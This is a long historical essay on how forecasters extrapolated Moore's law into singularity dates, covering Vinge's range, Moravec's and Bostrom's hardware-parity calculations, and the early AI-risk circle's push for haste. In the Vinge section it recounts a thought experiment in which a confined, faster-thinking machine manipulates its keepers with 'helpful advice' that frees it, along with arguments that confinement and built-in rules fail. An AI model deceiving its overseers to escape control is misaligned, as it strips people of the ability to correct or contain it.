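# Trend-derived singularity dates and the urgency of early AI risk work

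## How a computing trend became a date, and who took the date seriously

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines, or people working through machines, become more intelligent than any human being. Writers use the term in several senses. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularized it, used it to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil uses it for a later point, when machine computation vastly exceeds all human thought. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Singularity* adds the British mathematician I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which a machine able to improve its own intelligence does so repeatedly.

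Between the late 1980s and the late 2000s, several writers predicted the year of the singularity by extending the rate at which computers were improving and estimating when a machine would match the human brain. A year obtained this way is a trend-derived date. Some readers drew practical conclusions from these dates, including the first people to work on AI risk, the danger that superhuman machines would destroy or displace humanity. They argued that short timescales were a reason to work fast, to pass over regulation and universities, and to treat the transition to such machines as a race.

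### Moore's law

The trend behind most of the dates began as a forecast about manufacturing costs. In the mid-1960s Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Each point showed the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component, for chips developed between 1959 and 1964. That number was doubling about once a year. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) extended the line from about 50 components to 65,000 in 1975. Moore saw no reason for the rate to change for at least ten years, and he made no claim about the years after that.

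In 1975 Moore lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. Carver Mead gave the prediction the name "Moore's law." The Computer History Museum describes it as self-fulfilling, because the industry adopted it as a schedule and had its engineers work to meet it. A trend sustained this way depends on continued funding.

Moore had counted components, but the futurists needed to know how much computing a given sum of money would buy. In the version they commonly used, which Kurzweil gives in *Turing's Prophecy*, the same money buys a computer twice as fast, with twice the memory, every 18 months. Kurzweil traces the pattern back to the card-based machines of the 1890 American census, long before there were chips. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, was more careful in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He conceded that it was unclear exactly what Moore's law meant. The doubling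 time could be one year, two years or whatever the latest data showed, and the thing that doubled could be density or speed. He proposed using the name for exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar.

The predicted date depends on the assumed doubling time. A thousandfold improvement takes about ten doublings, or ten years at Moore's original rate, fifteen at Kurzweil's and twenty at Moore's revised one.

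### From the trend to a year

To get a date from the curve, a forecaster estimates how many operations per second the human brain performs, then extends the curve until a computer performs as many, a point called hardware parity. The forecaster must also make an assumption about software, usually that it will be ready at the same time as the hardware or soon after.

The middle step is arithmetic. If the brain performs *B* operations per second, today's machine performs *C*, and computing power doubles every *T* years, then machines will match the brain in *T* × log₂(*B*/*C*) years. Because of the logarithm, even a large error about the brain moves the date little. If matching the brain takes ten times more computing power than assumed, machines must double in power 3.3 more times, which Bostrom estimated would take three to five years. Estimates of the brain's computing power in the 1990s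 differed by a factor of a thousand, depending on whether the author counted signals between neurons or scaled up from the retina. At the doubling times then in use, that difference moves the date by only ten to fifteen years.

This strength of the method helps explain why people who knew how little anyone understood about the brain still trusted the result. But an error in the doubling time lengthens or shortens the whole wait, and the formula is useless if the trend stops. Bostrom doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years. He also allowed for a delay of up to a decade between the world's best supercomputer reaching a given speed and AI researchers being able to use machines that fast.

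The assumption about software had much weaker support. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) asserts that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". He had reached this view by experience. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls working on computer vision in the early 1970s and finding the laboratory's mainframe hopelessly slow even for that. The computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million operations per second for decades. When they grew faster in the 1990s, robots began to manage tasks such as driving long distances at speed.

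Moravec's own adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed. He held that existing computers were already sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. On his view, hardware parity is almost no help in predicting when we will have human-level AI, meaning a machine that matches people across the range of intellectual work. Moravec's evidence shows that slow machines had held robotics back, but not that fast ones would be enough for everything else.

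Others who used the hardware curve were less sure than Moravec that software would keep pace. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, expected many false starts in the programming, so self-aware machines would come only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. Bostrom thought neuroscience might supply the necessary principles by 2012, and called his fifteen-year figure "a wild guess". A trend-derived date therefore combines a measured curve with a personal judgement about software, and that judgement can easily affect the date more than the curve does.

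For a time, few published forecasts used any other method. Muehlhauser (2016), reviewing past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that the best available collection held only three individual forecasts of human-level AI, or something like it, published between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Moravec and one was by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computing power to the level of the brain. Most AI researchers had seen the optimism of the 1960s fail and had become wary of predicting dates.

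### Good's dates

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War, was predicting dates for advances in machine intelligence before Moore drew his trend line. In a 1959 report he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a span from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date for an explosive development in science driven by machines. In his best-known statement, from 1965, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Such a machine could design better machines, and he thought it more probable than not that people would build one within the twentieth century. Muehlhauser reports that by 1970 Good's estimate was "c. 1994 ± 10".

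Good presented the first two of these as guesses. He came closer to the later method in 1970, when he sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and used their history to make predictions. His estimate of the time until the event had also grown, from 16 years when he wrote in 1962 to 24 years in 1970.

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) also suggested that people start an association for dealing with the dangers of the ultraintelligent machine. He hoped they would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, four years before the earliest date in his range. Good treated the near date as a reason to start discussion early, and he did not ask anyone to build the machine sooner.

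### The extropians and the Singularity Institute

Nobody took up Good's proposal at the time. The nearest equivalent grew out of the extropian mailing list, an email forum that opened in 1991. Its subscribers were mostly transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human life and abilities. They discussed AI, freezing the dead for later revival, and copying minds into computers. Bostrom joined in 1995, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, took part as a teenager. Forecasts circulated there as news. One message, headed *ANNOUNCEMENT: Moravec paper*, carried the abstract of a 1998 article in which Moravec predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s.

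Some subscribers began to call themselves singularitarians, meaning that they saw the singularity as a goal to work towards. To pursue that goal, Yudkowsky and his supporters founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in July 2000. The idea for the institute had come up that May at a gathering hosted by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation.

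Nanotechnology was also what many of them feared most. The engineer Eric Drexler had popularised the idea of molecular nanotechnology, machines that would build things atom by atom and could presumably build weapons too. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make nuclear war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. He expected their arrival to lead quickly to a war that might kill everyone. To avoid this, he proposed creating a superhuman AI with the power to prevent catastrophe, which is why an organisation so worried about human extinction set out to build AI in a hurry.

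Of the 65 individual forecasts that Muehlhauser classified, 18 came from a small circle of futurists who met on the extropian list and a successor named SL4, or who corresponded regularly with people there. Their dates are therefore not independent opinions. The collection may also over-represent this circle, because contractors working with Yudkowsky's own institute assembled it.

### Forecasts, ranges, target dates and deadlines

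People on the list used years for different purposes, and later readers have often run them together.

A *forecast* is the year in which someone expects an event. Good's 1978 was a forecast, and so was the year 2020 that Yudkowsky gave for AI in September 1999, though his was conditional. He marked it "CRNS", for "Current Rate No Singularity", meaning the time at which a technology arrives if nobody intervenes and no rival technology comes first. An argument that something could happen by a certain year is weaker than a forecast. Bostrom's 1998 paper outlined "the case for" superhuman AI within the first third of this century. In 2008 he added a postscript saying that he had never meant to deny the case against, and that he gave superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, less than a 50% chance by 2033.

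An author who gives a *range* would be surprised if the singularity fell outside it. Vinge's range was 2005 to 2030, so quoting him as predicting 2005 mistakes the edge of his range for its centre. The extropians could make the same mistake. In an exchange from early 2001, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, one subscriber jokingly complained that the singularity had moved up from 2035 to 2025 and now to 2008, before the mortgage was paid off. The reply was to keep up the payments, because the range still ran to 2020. A year later, in *Re: When Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2002) gave his range as 2005 to 2020 and said 2008 to 2015 was the more likely part.

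A *target date* is the year by which someone intends to finish. In the message *Re: Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (1999) gave 2020 as his estimate for the field without him, but added that he would like to have AI done by 2005. The Plan set a target of 2010, preferably 2005, and described this as "not the most likely date". In his announcement to the list, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) made even 2010 conditional on starting soon.

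A *deadline* is the year after which finishing would be too late, and it depends on something outside the project. For Yudkowsky, that was the arrival of nanotechnology, which he expected around 2010 or earlier, and he worked backwards from there to his target for AI. When 2010 passed without a singularity, that counted against his nanotechnology estimate and meant the project had missed its target, but it did not refute any forecast he had made about AI.

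### The principal dates

Kurzweil's dates are the most famous. He has repeatedly claimed that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can, and that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). In a 2001 essay, excerpted in A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way's *Ray Kurzweil* (2004), he expected $1,000 of hardware to match the capacity of one human brain in 2023. He published the 2045 date in 2005, five years after Yudkowsky's Plan, so it cannot have caused the Plan's haste.

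The table also includes Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who called for giving up research into some dangerous technologies, and the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg. Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

| Author | Stated | Event dated | Year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988, as recalled in 2004 | Hardware parity in a $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 | Falling cost of computing |
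| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 (range) | Hardware trend |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity | 2021 (forecast) | Growth in computing speed |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Hardware parity in a supercomputer | 2004–2008 or 2015–2024, for a low or high brain estimate | Moore's law |
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | Completion of a self-improving AI | 2010, preferably 2005 (target date) | Expected arrival of nanotechnology |
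| Joy | 2000 | Computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 | 2030 (forecast) | Moore's law, continued by molecular electronics |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | Hardware parity for $1,000 | 2023 (forecast) | Moore's law, extended |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI; singularity in his own sense | 2029; 2045 (forecasts) | Law of accelerating returns, his claim that exponential progress outlasts any single technology |
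| Goertzel | 2006 | Singularity | Within ten years (target date) | What a determined effort might achieve |
| Legg | 2009 | Human-level AI | 2028 (forecast) | Computing trend and personal judgement |

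## Vernor Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030

Vinge worked in the mathematics department at San Diego State University and had published science fiction since the 1960s. He says in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* that his first printed piece on the singularity was a short opinion article in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He presented the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

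### How he arrived at the range

Vinge described four ways this might happen. Engineers might build superhumanly intelligent computers. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single intelligence. People might become so closely linked to their computers that they counted as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The first three depended heavily on better hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Vinge cited Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* as his source for that rate, and he based his thirty-year estimate "largely on this trend".

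The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" has no fixed deadline if people can keep repeating it. Vinge therefore gave calendar years, saying that he would be surprised if the event occurred before 2005 or after 2030. These dates made his forecast possible to check, but he did not say how surprised he would be or show a calculation for either end of the range. Thirty years from 1993 is 2023, so the range also extended seven years past the estimate it was meant to clarify.

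The nearest thing to a derivation is his account of a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer manufacturer, held in August 1992 on "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". Vinge credited his account to a personal communication from Kurt Thearling. As he noted, the title hardly suggested a gathering of sceptics. The participants generally agreed that minds can exist in nonbiological materials and that algorithms are central to them, but they disagreed about how much computing the brain does:

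- A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within three orders of magnitude of the brain, a factor of a thousand.
- The majority accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware parity was ten to forty years away.
- Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. On that view the machines of 1992 might fall short by as much as ten orders of magnitude, a factor of ten billion.

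The majority's figure puts parity between about 2002 and 2032, which is very close to Vinge's range, though he did not say that he took his range from it. Since he expected software to lag well behind hardware, his range for superhuman intelligence should have ended well after the range for parity, but it ended about two years earlier. If parity had come in the early 2030s, as most of the workshop thought possible, Vinge's forecast would have failed even though the hardware had arrived on time.

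Nor did the workshop provide much independent support, since most of its participants were endorsing an estimate that Moravec had already published.

### What would have counted as failure

Ten orders of magnitude is about 33 doublings. At one doubling every 18 months, extending the curve would have moved parity from the 2000s or 2010s to about 2042. Vinge instead concluded that if the brain was that far ahead, there might never be a singularity.

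His reason was that each generation of chips is more complicated to design than the last, so engineers would have to automate more and more of the design work to keep up the pace. If machines were very far from intelligence, this automation would fail, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would have some very powerful computers but could not improve them further. They would probably see the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

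Vinge said in advance what would count against his range, and when, which few forecasters do. A levelling-off in hardware performance in the early 2000s would have been strong evidence against the range, but continued growth would have shown only that one obstacle was absent. In comments added to the essay in 2003, Vinge himself wrote that the passage had missed the strongest argument against the singularity, which was that people might have all the hardware they needed and still be unable to organize it into a superhuman mind.

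He expressed this worry as a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the maximum effectiveness of software rises only in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. When hardware power doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm grows by the same amount each time, so exponential progress in hardware produces only linear progress in what computers can do. Vinge had already admitted in 1998 that the law was "a bungle" as stated, because he had no way to measure the effectiveness of software. The law still shows that his date depended on programmers being able to turn extra computing power into extra intelligence.

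Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, combined the two worries. Large software projects would fail more and more spectacularly, customers would stop paying for faster hardware that nobody could exploit, and manufacturers would slow down. Moore's law would then fail even though chips had not reached a physical limit. In 1993 he had instead expected engineers to become unable to design better chips.

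In September 1998 Vinge ranked the possible outcomes by likelihood for the extropian list, while remarking that betting on them was foolish. He ranked a very sudden singularity arising from large numbers of small, connected devices first. "No Singularity", because people never learn to manage complex software, came second, ahead of every gentler route to a singularity. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) advised computing professionals not to "buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", and to work out several scenarios instead. Although he had derived his own range from a trend, he used it in a way that fits this advice. He treated the singularity as one scenario among several, and the range was his estimate of when it would happen if hardware kept improving and software kept up.

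### Why he thought bans and confinement would fail

Vinge argued in the 1993 paper that if the singularity can happen, nobody can prevent it. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This applies to each intermediate step as well as to the final machine. A government that wanted to stop superhuman intelligence would have to give up a long series of useful products, and its rivals would profit from every one.

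Vinge went further and claimed that progress would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were in deadly fear of it. His reasoning does not support this claim. It is much stronger against a ban by one country than against one that all countries want. If every government were enforcing a ban, the "someone else" would have to be a state cheating in secret or a private group working unnoticed, and Vinge did not explain how either would manage it. The only prohibition he mentioned was the fictional one in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*.

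If people could not prevent such a machine, they might still hope to control it. Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines physically or restricting them with built-in rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house, able to communicate only with masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters. Over a few years of the prisoner's time, Vinge thought, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

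Vinge called a mind that is human in quality but much faster "weakly superhuman". He thought a strongly superhuman mind would differ from it as much as a human mind differs from a dog's. A dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. If a confined mind could outwit its captors by speed alone, a strongly superhuman one would be even harder to confine.

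Vinge had a different objection to rules built into the machine's mind, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. He thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version. This extends his argument against bans to safety measures, and it depends on safety making machines less capable. If a developer could make a machine safe without making it less useful, competitors would have no reason to leave the rules out.

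### Starting conditions and intelligence amplification

The remaining option was to influence how the singularity began. Vinge wrote that small things trigger even the largest avalanche, and that people still had "the freedom to establish initial conditions". He admitted that it might not be clear which nudge was right.

Vinge wrote most about intelligence amplification, which means using computers to make people more capable instead of building a separate artificial mind. He thought it was very likely an easier route to superhumanity than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems of building a mind. Many of his proposals were modest, such as admitting teams of humans and computers to chess tournaments and developing software to help groups think better than their members could alone. Others involved surgery, such as a direct connection to the brain. Even at 100 bits per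 second, this would help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only through menus. The Internet was advancing fastest of all, and he thought it might bring about the singularity first.

Vinge did not ask anyone to neglect AI research or cut its funding. He had hoped to find that amplification was clearly safer, but could not. Enhanced individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", and humans have aggression evolved over millions of years that a machine designed from scratch might lack. He felt sure only that amplification deserved consideration and might give people more options.

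He became somewhat more confident later. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, presented amplification as a way to try for a "soft takeoff", a transition lasting years, instead of a "hard takeoff" that might take less than 100 hours. Amplified researchers might not slow events down, but they could keep up with them and exert some thoughtful control. He acknowledged that human aggression was a danger, and suggested reducing it by encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military research, and by spreading the benefits to as many people as possible.

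### Whether the conclusions need the date

None of these arguments depends on a particular year. If competition defeats bans, it would do so in 2100 as well as in 2020. The prisoner's escape depends on how much faster the machine thinks than its keepers, whenever someone builds it. Amplification comes closest, because amplified people can guide the arrival of AI only if they exist first. But that argument depends on the order in which the two technologies arrive, which a forecast for superhuman intelligence in general does not give.

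When Vinge restated his position in 1998, he left out the range of dates. The economist Robin Hanson had invited 34 people to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Thirteen did, and Vinge's replies reduced his position to two claims. He held that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result if technical progress continued "for another few years", and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any in the past. Hanson complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon the singularity would come but did not treat them as part of the concept, and would not elaborate on or defend them.

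Vinge came to think that the speed of the transition mattered most for planning. In his 2003 comments, he wrote that foresight might make a difference in a soft takeoff, which he then imagined lasting decades or even more than a century. A hard takeoff would be very difficult to plan for. The range of 2005 to 2030 does not indicate which of the two to expect.

The date affected how pressing the subject felt. Writers had often placed superhuman intelligence a million years away, where, as Vinge put it in 1998, it was "a comforting goal". The thought that it might come within a few decades was unsettling, but he did not tell anyone to hurry. In the same replies he described two states with military programmes for superhuman intelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. As they spied on each other with improving technology, the race would shrink to a few final hours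 in which both took very large risks. He thought this might cause human extinction.

His argument against bans can still be used to argue for racing. If someone else will build the machine anyway, a person who trusts their own intentions has a reason to build it first. Vinge did not draw that conclusion, and he was wary of the enthusiasm that might encourage it. Replying to Yudkowsky, who had called the singularity both good and practically inevitable, he admitted to "great emotional resonance" with the idea but warned that many successful ideologies had paired those two claims, whether or not they were true.

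### The range in 2010

In a July 2010 talk at a conference on applications of AI, Vinge (2010) reported that his friends now asked him whether they were on schedule. He kept the range unchanged, as he had in 2003. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome for the near future, provided that no catastrophe came first.

By then the early 2000s had passed without the levelling-off that Vinge had named as a sign of failure. The fastest computers performed more than a million billion operations per second, and he judged that hardware was still on track with Moravec's projections. As evidence of progress in AI itself, he cited the spread of computer models and Bayesian statistics through the sciences. He expected the next few years of work on self-driving cars and machine translation to be "profoundly interesting".

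He also relied less on the single curve than he had in 1993. He now counted hundreds of thousands of researchers working along several routes, many without knowing that they were contributing to a singularity, and said that watching them felt like seeing "not a trend, but an avalanche". He considered the variety of routes one of the strongest reasons to expect a singularity. It makes a singularity more likely, since one route can fail without stopping the others, but it gives no particular reason to expect it by 2030. He offered no new calculation for that year, which is a little over three years away as of December 2026.

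## The hardware dates of Hans Moravec and Nick Bostrom

Vinge borrowed his trend from Moravec, who had estimated how much computing a brain does and how fast machines were catching up. Moravec, a roboticist, began with the one piece of nervous tissue whose work he had programmed computers to do.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compared the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, with robot-vision programs. Both detect edges and movement in images. About a million fibres run from the retina to the brain, each carrying a signal about edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 10⁹, operations per second.

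Moravec scaled this figure up to the whole brain by comparing the brain's size with the retina's, but he measured size differently in two successive books. In *Mind Children* (1988), he compared numbers of neurons and estimated 10¹³ operations per second for the brain, ten thousand times the figure for the retina. In his next book, ten years later, he compared volumes because, as he explained in 2004, neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so his estimate rose to 10¹⁴.

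Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second allows only 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together, without imitating each cell.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess Deep Blue did the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² operations per second, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov used his brainpower for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, which would make the two figures agree. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and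 a tenth or a hundredth would have been just as plausible.

### Moravec's dates

A date for hardware parity also depends on how much the computer may cost. Moravec had been making such forecasts since 1974, and he changed his mind about the price more than about the trend. At first he put the brain at 10¹² operations per second. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, by wiring together a million of the new microprocessors. By the end of the 1970s it was clear that nobody would pay for this, and he began to forecast parity on a supercomputer in about twenty years.

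In *Mind Children*, Moravec forecast that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. (In 2004 he remembered the second price as $10,000, and the date as 2020 or 2030.) Closing the ten-thousandfold gap in price takes about 13 doublings, or twenty years at 18 months each. The choice of price therefore moved the date further than a thousandfold error in estimating the brain's computing power would have.

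The forecast for the supercomputer came true early. Moravec reported that by 2004 Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers, at a cost of about $6 million, and measured their combined speed at more than 10¹³ operations per second.

In 1998 Moravec based his date on when a $1,000 computer would match the human brain. The largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he saw no reason why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to do the work of one person. He predicted that cheap machines would be powerful enough in the 2020s.

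Moravec's figures allow a rough check of his date, "the 2020s". AI programs in 1998 had about 5 × 10⁸ operations per second available, which is 17.6 doublings short of 10¹⁴. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, they would reach 10¹⁴ in 2033, 2024 and 2016, so his date fits the middle rate and allows for some slowdown. He thought progress might speed up further. He recalled that experienced engineers wrote many articles in the mid-1970s warning that chips were close to their limits, and that chips then improved faster than before.

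These dates were for hardware, and Moravec usually gave later ones for machines that could think like people. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) described four generations of robots, each lasting a decade. The first would have the brainpower of a reptile, the second would learn like mammals, the third would model the world like primates, and the fourth, arriving between 2030 and 2040, would be able to reason. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines running at 10¹⁴ operations per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, some twenty years or more after he expected home computers to reach that speed. Yet in an exchange with a reader in April 1998, he wrote of working towards "AI around 2020". His dates for cheap hardware mostly stayed between 2020 and 2030, while his dates for AI ranged over thirty years.

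In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) openly described how his dates had moved. In 1978 he had predicted humanlike performance within ten years, given a crash programme. In 1988 he "rescheduled" it for forty years ahead, and in 1998 it was still forty years ahead. Charles Platt had complained to Vinge about something very similar. Moravec explained that his estimate of the difficulty had risen slightly, and that faster growth in computing power had made up for only part of the rise. He thought his time scale was probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run, and he expected to correct it again in a book dated 2008.

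### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as his lower estimate and calculated an upper one from the brain's wiring. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 connections each, about 100 signals a second along each connection, and 5 bits in each signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he wrote as 10¹⁷. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, which makes much of the brain's processing redundant.

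The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. To reach the lower estimate, machines had to become 67 times faster. That is 6.1 doublings, which would take about six years at one doubling every 12 months, or nine years at one every 18 months. The table gives the same calculation for the upper estimate, both as Bostrom wrote it and before rounding.

| Operations per second needed | Speed-up from December 1997 | Doublings | Year, doubling every 12 months | Year, doubling every 18 months | Bostrom's years |
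|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 67 times | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ | 67,000 times | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015 and 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 170,000 times | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | – |

Bostrom's years for the upper estimate are one or two years later than his stated figures imply. The unrounded product gives exactly the years he published, which suggests he calculated with it and rounded it only in the text.

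Bostrom could calculate the hardware requirements, but for software he proposed copying the way the brain learns. Researchers would need to discover the brain's learning rules and the rough layout of a newborn's cortex, then build a large artificial network with the same rules and layout and let it learn from cameras, microphones and people. He argued that the layout might be fairly simple, because one part of the cortex can take over the work of another. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, it came to respond to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille.

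Bostrom supported his guess that the neuroscience would take fifteen years by pointing out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed in 1982 and that researchers' instruments were improving. This shows that the field was moving quickly, but it is little evidence of how far there was to go. On the lower estimate of the brain's computing power, the hardware would be ready by 2008 and the neuroscience only in 2012, so the date for human-level AI came from his guess rather than from Moore's law.

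### Why the dates seemed robust

As the table shows, the thousandfold gap between the two estimates of the brain adds only ten doublings. Moravec had raised his own estimate a hundredfold between 1974 and 1998, which delayed his date by less than seven years at the pace of the late 1990s. In 2005 Bostrom added a figure of about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second for a whole brain, based on the Blue Brain project, which planned to simulate the brain's cells in close detail. That was some sixteen doublings beyond the fastest computer of 2005, which still puts the date between 2022 and 2030.

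Both men also used the hardware figures to explain away the failures of earlier AI forecasts. Bostrom wrote that AI researchers in the 1970s had computers about as powerful as an insect's nervous system and achieved roughly insect-level intelligence. He expected human-equivalent hardware soon and thought it would remove the cause of the past failures. This argument assumes that slow hardware was the only important cause, which critics of Moravec's paper questioned.

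### Objections in 1998

Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out a bias in the evidence. Moravec had shown that progress in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition followed computer speed. According to Hanson, many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they believed that computing power limited progress there. They had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and such problems gave no particular reason to expect progress to follow hardware.

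Moravec answered that those researchers had made a giant mistake by trying to copy the conscious surface of human thought, when most of what makes people intelligent is unconscious and requires enormous amounts of computing power and knowledge. Hanson then asked whether gathering that knowledge would keep pace with hardware. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vast computing power, but he maintained that "under current circumstances" computing power determined the rate of progress. He was describing circumstances in 1998, and his forecast depended on the claim remaining true for decades.

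Wlodzislaw Duch, a computational intelligence researcher, similarly objected that speed was just one necessary condition. He recalled that the leaders of the Fifth Generation project had emphasised how many logical inferences per second their machines would perform, but little had come of the project.

Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was a good guide to the rest of the brain, because it is flat and highly specialised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more computing. His own rough count of signals in the cortex gave 10¹⁶ operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Sandberg also thought that comparing numbers of neurons instead of volumes showed Moravec's estimate to be 10 to 100 times too low. But by his count the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and scaling up by that ratio gives 10¹² to 10¹³, which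 is lower than Moravec's estimate. Moravec defended using volume because evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones, and would favour whichever did more computing in the same space. He admitted that the retina might do more or less computing for its volume than average brain tissue, so he could not say whether his estimate was too high or too low.

### A reason for patience

Another reader, David Villa, asked why someone shouldn't spend $20 million on a supercomputer for AI right away. Moravec replied that computing power grows only linearly with spending but exponentially with time. He was happy to work "patiently" and did not want to campaign for a crash project that might bring AI a few years sooner. In the 1970s he had urged the opposite, when the computers available to AI researchers had stopped improving and waiting seemed to achieve nothing.

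Moravec illustrated the point with a model. Suppose 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers would succeed in 20 years. If their funders dismissed all but ten of them and spent the savings on supercomputers, the hardware would be adequate in 14 years. Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in that time. Hanson wrote that if hiring more people carried no penalty, the best plan would be to stop research now and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

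A near date for hardware does not by itself give AI researchers a reason to hurry, because if hardware limits the pace of progress, most of their work before it arrives saves little time. An argument for haste based on such a date needs a further premise, such as that a different danger will arrive first.

Bostrom did not argue for haste either, although his view of the risk was bleak. He thought the pursuit of profit and military advantage would bring AI to human level despite any resistance. Strong political opposition might arise after that, but he doubted it would produce an effective ban. He concluded that people would probably build superior machines even if nobody could guarantee that the machines would never harm people.

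Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, asked philosophers to start thinking about the ethical and policy questions because human-level AI might well appear within fifty years. He repeated the hardware calculation and added that "the exact numbers don't matter much here". He was right for this purpose, since a ten-year error makes little difference to someone who wants philosophers to take an interest before 2050, though it would ruin a plan to finish by 2010.

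### Bostrom's postscripts

Bostrom checked his forecast in four postscripts. In October 1998 he noted that the US Department of Energy had ordered a machine capable of 10¹³ operations per second for the year 2000, which was on trend or slightly ahead of it. In August 2000 he thought hardware was advancing somewhat faster than expected. IBM was planning a computer called Blue Gene that would exceed 10¹⁵ operations per second by about 2005.

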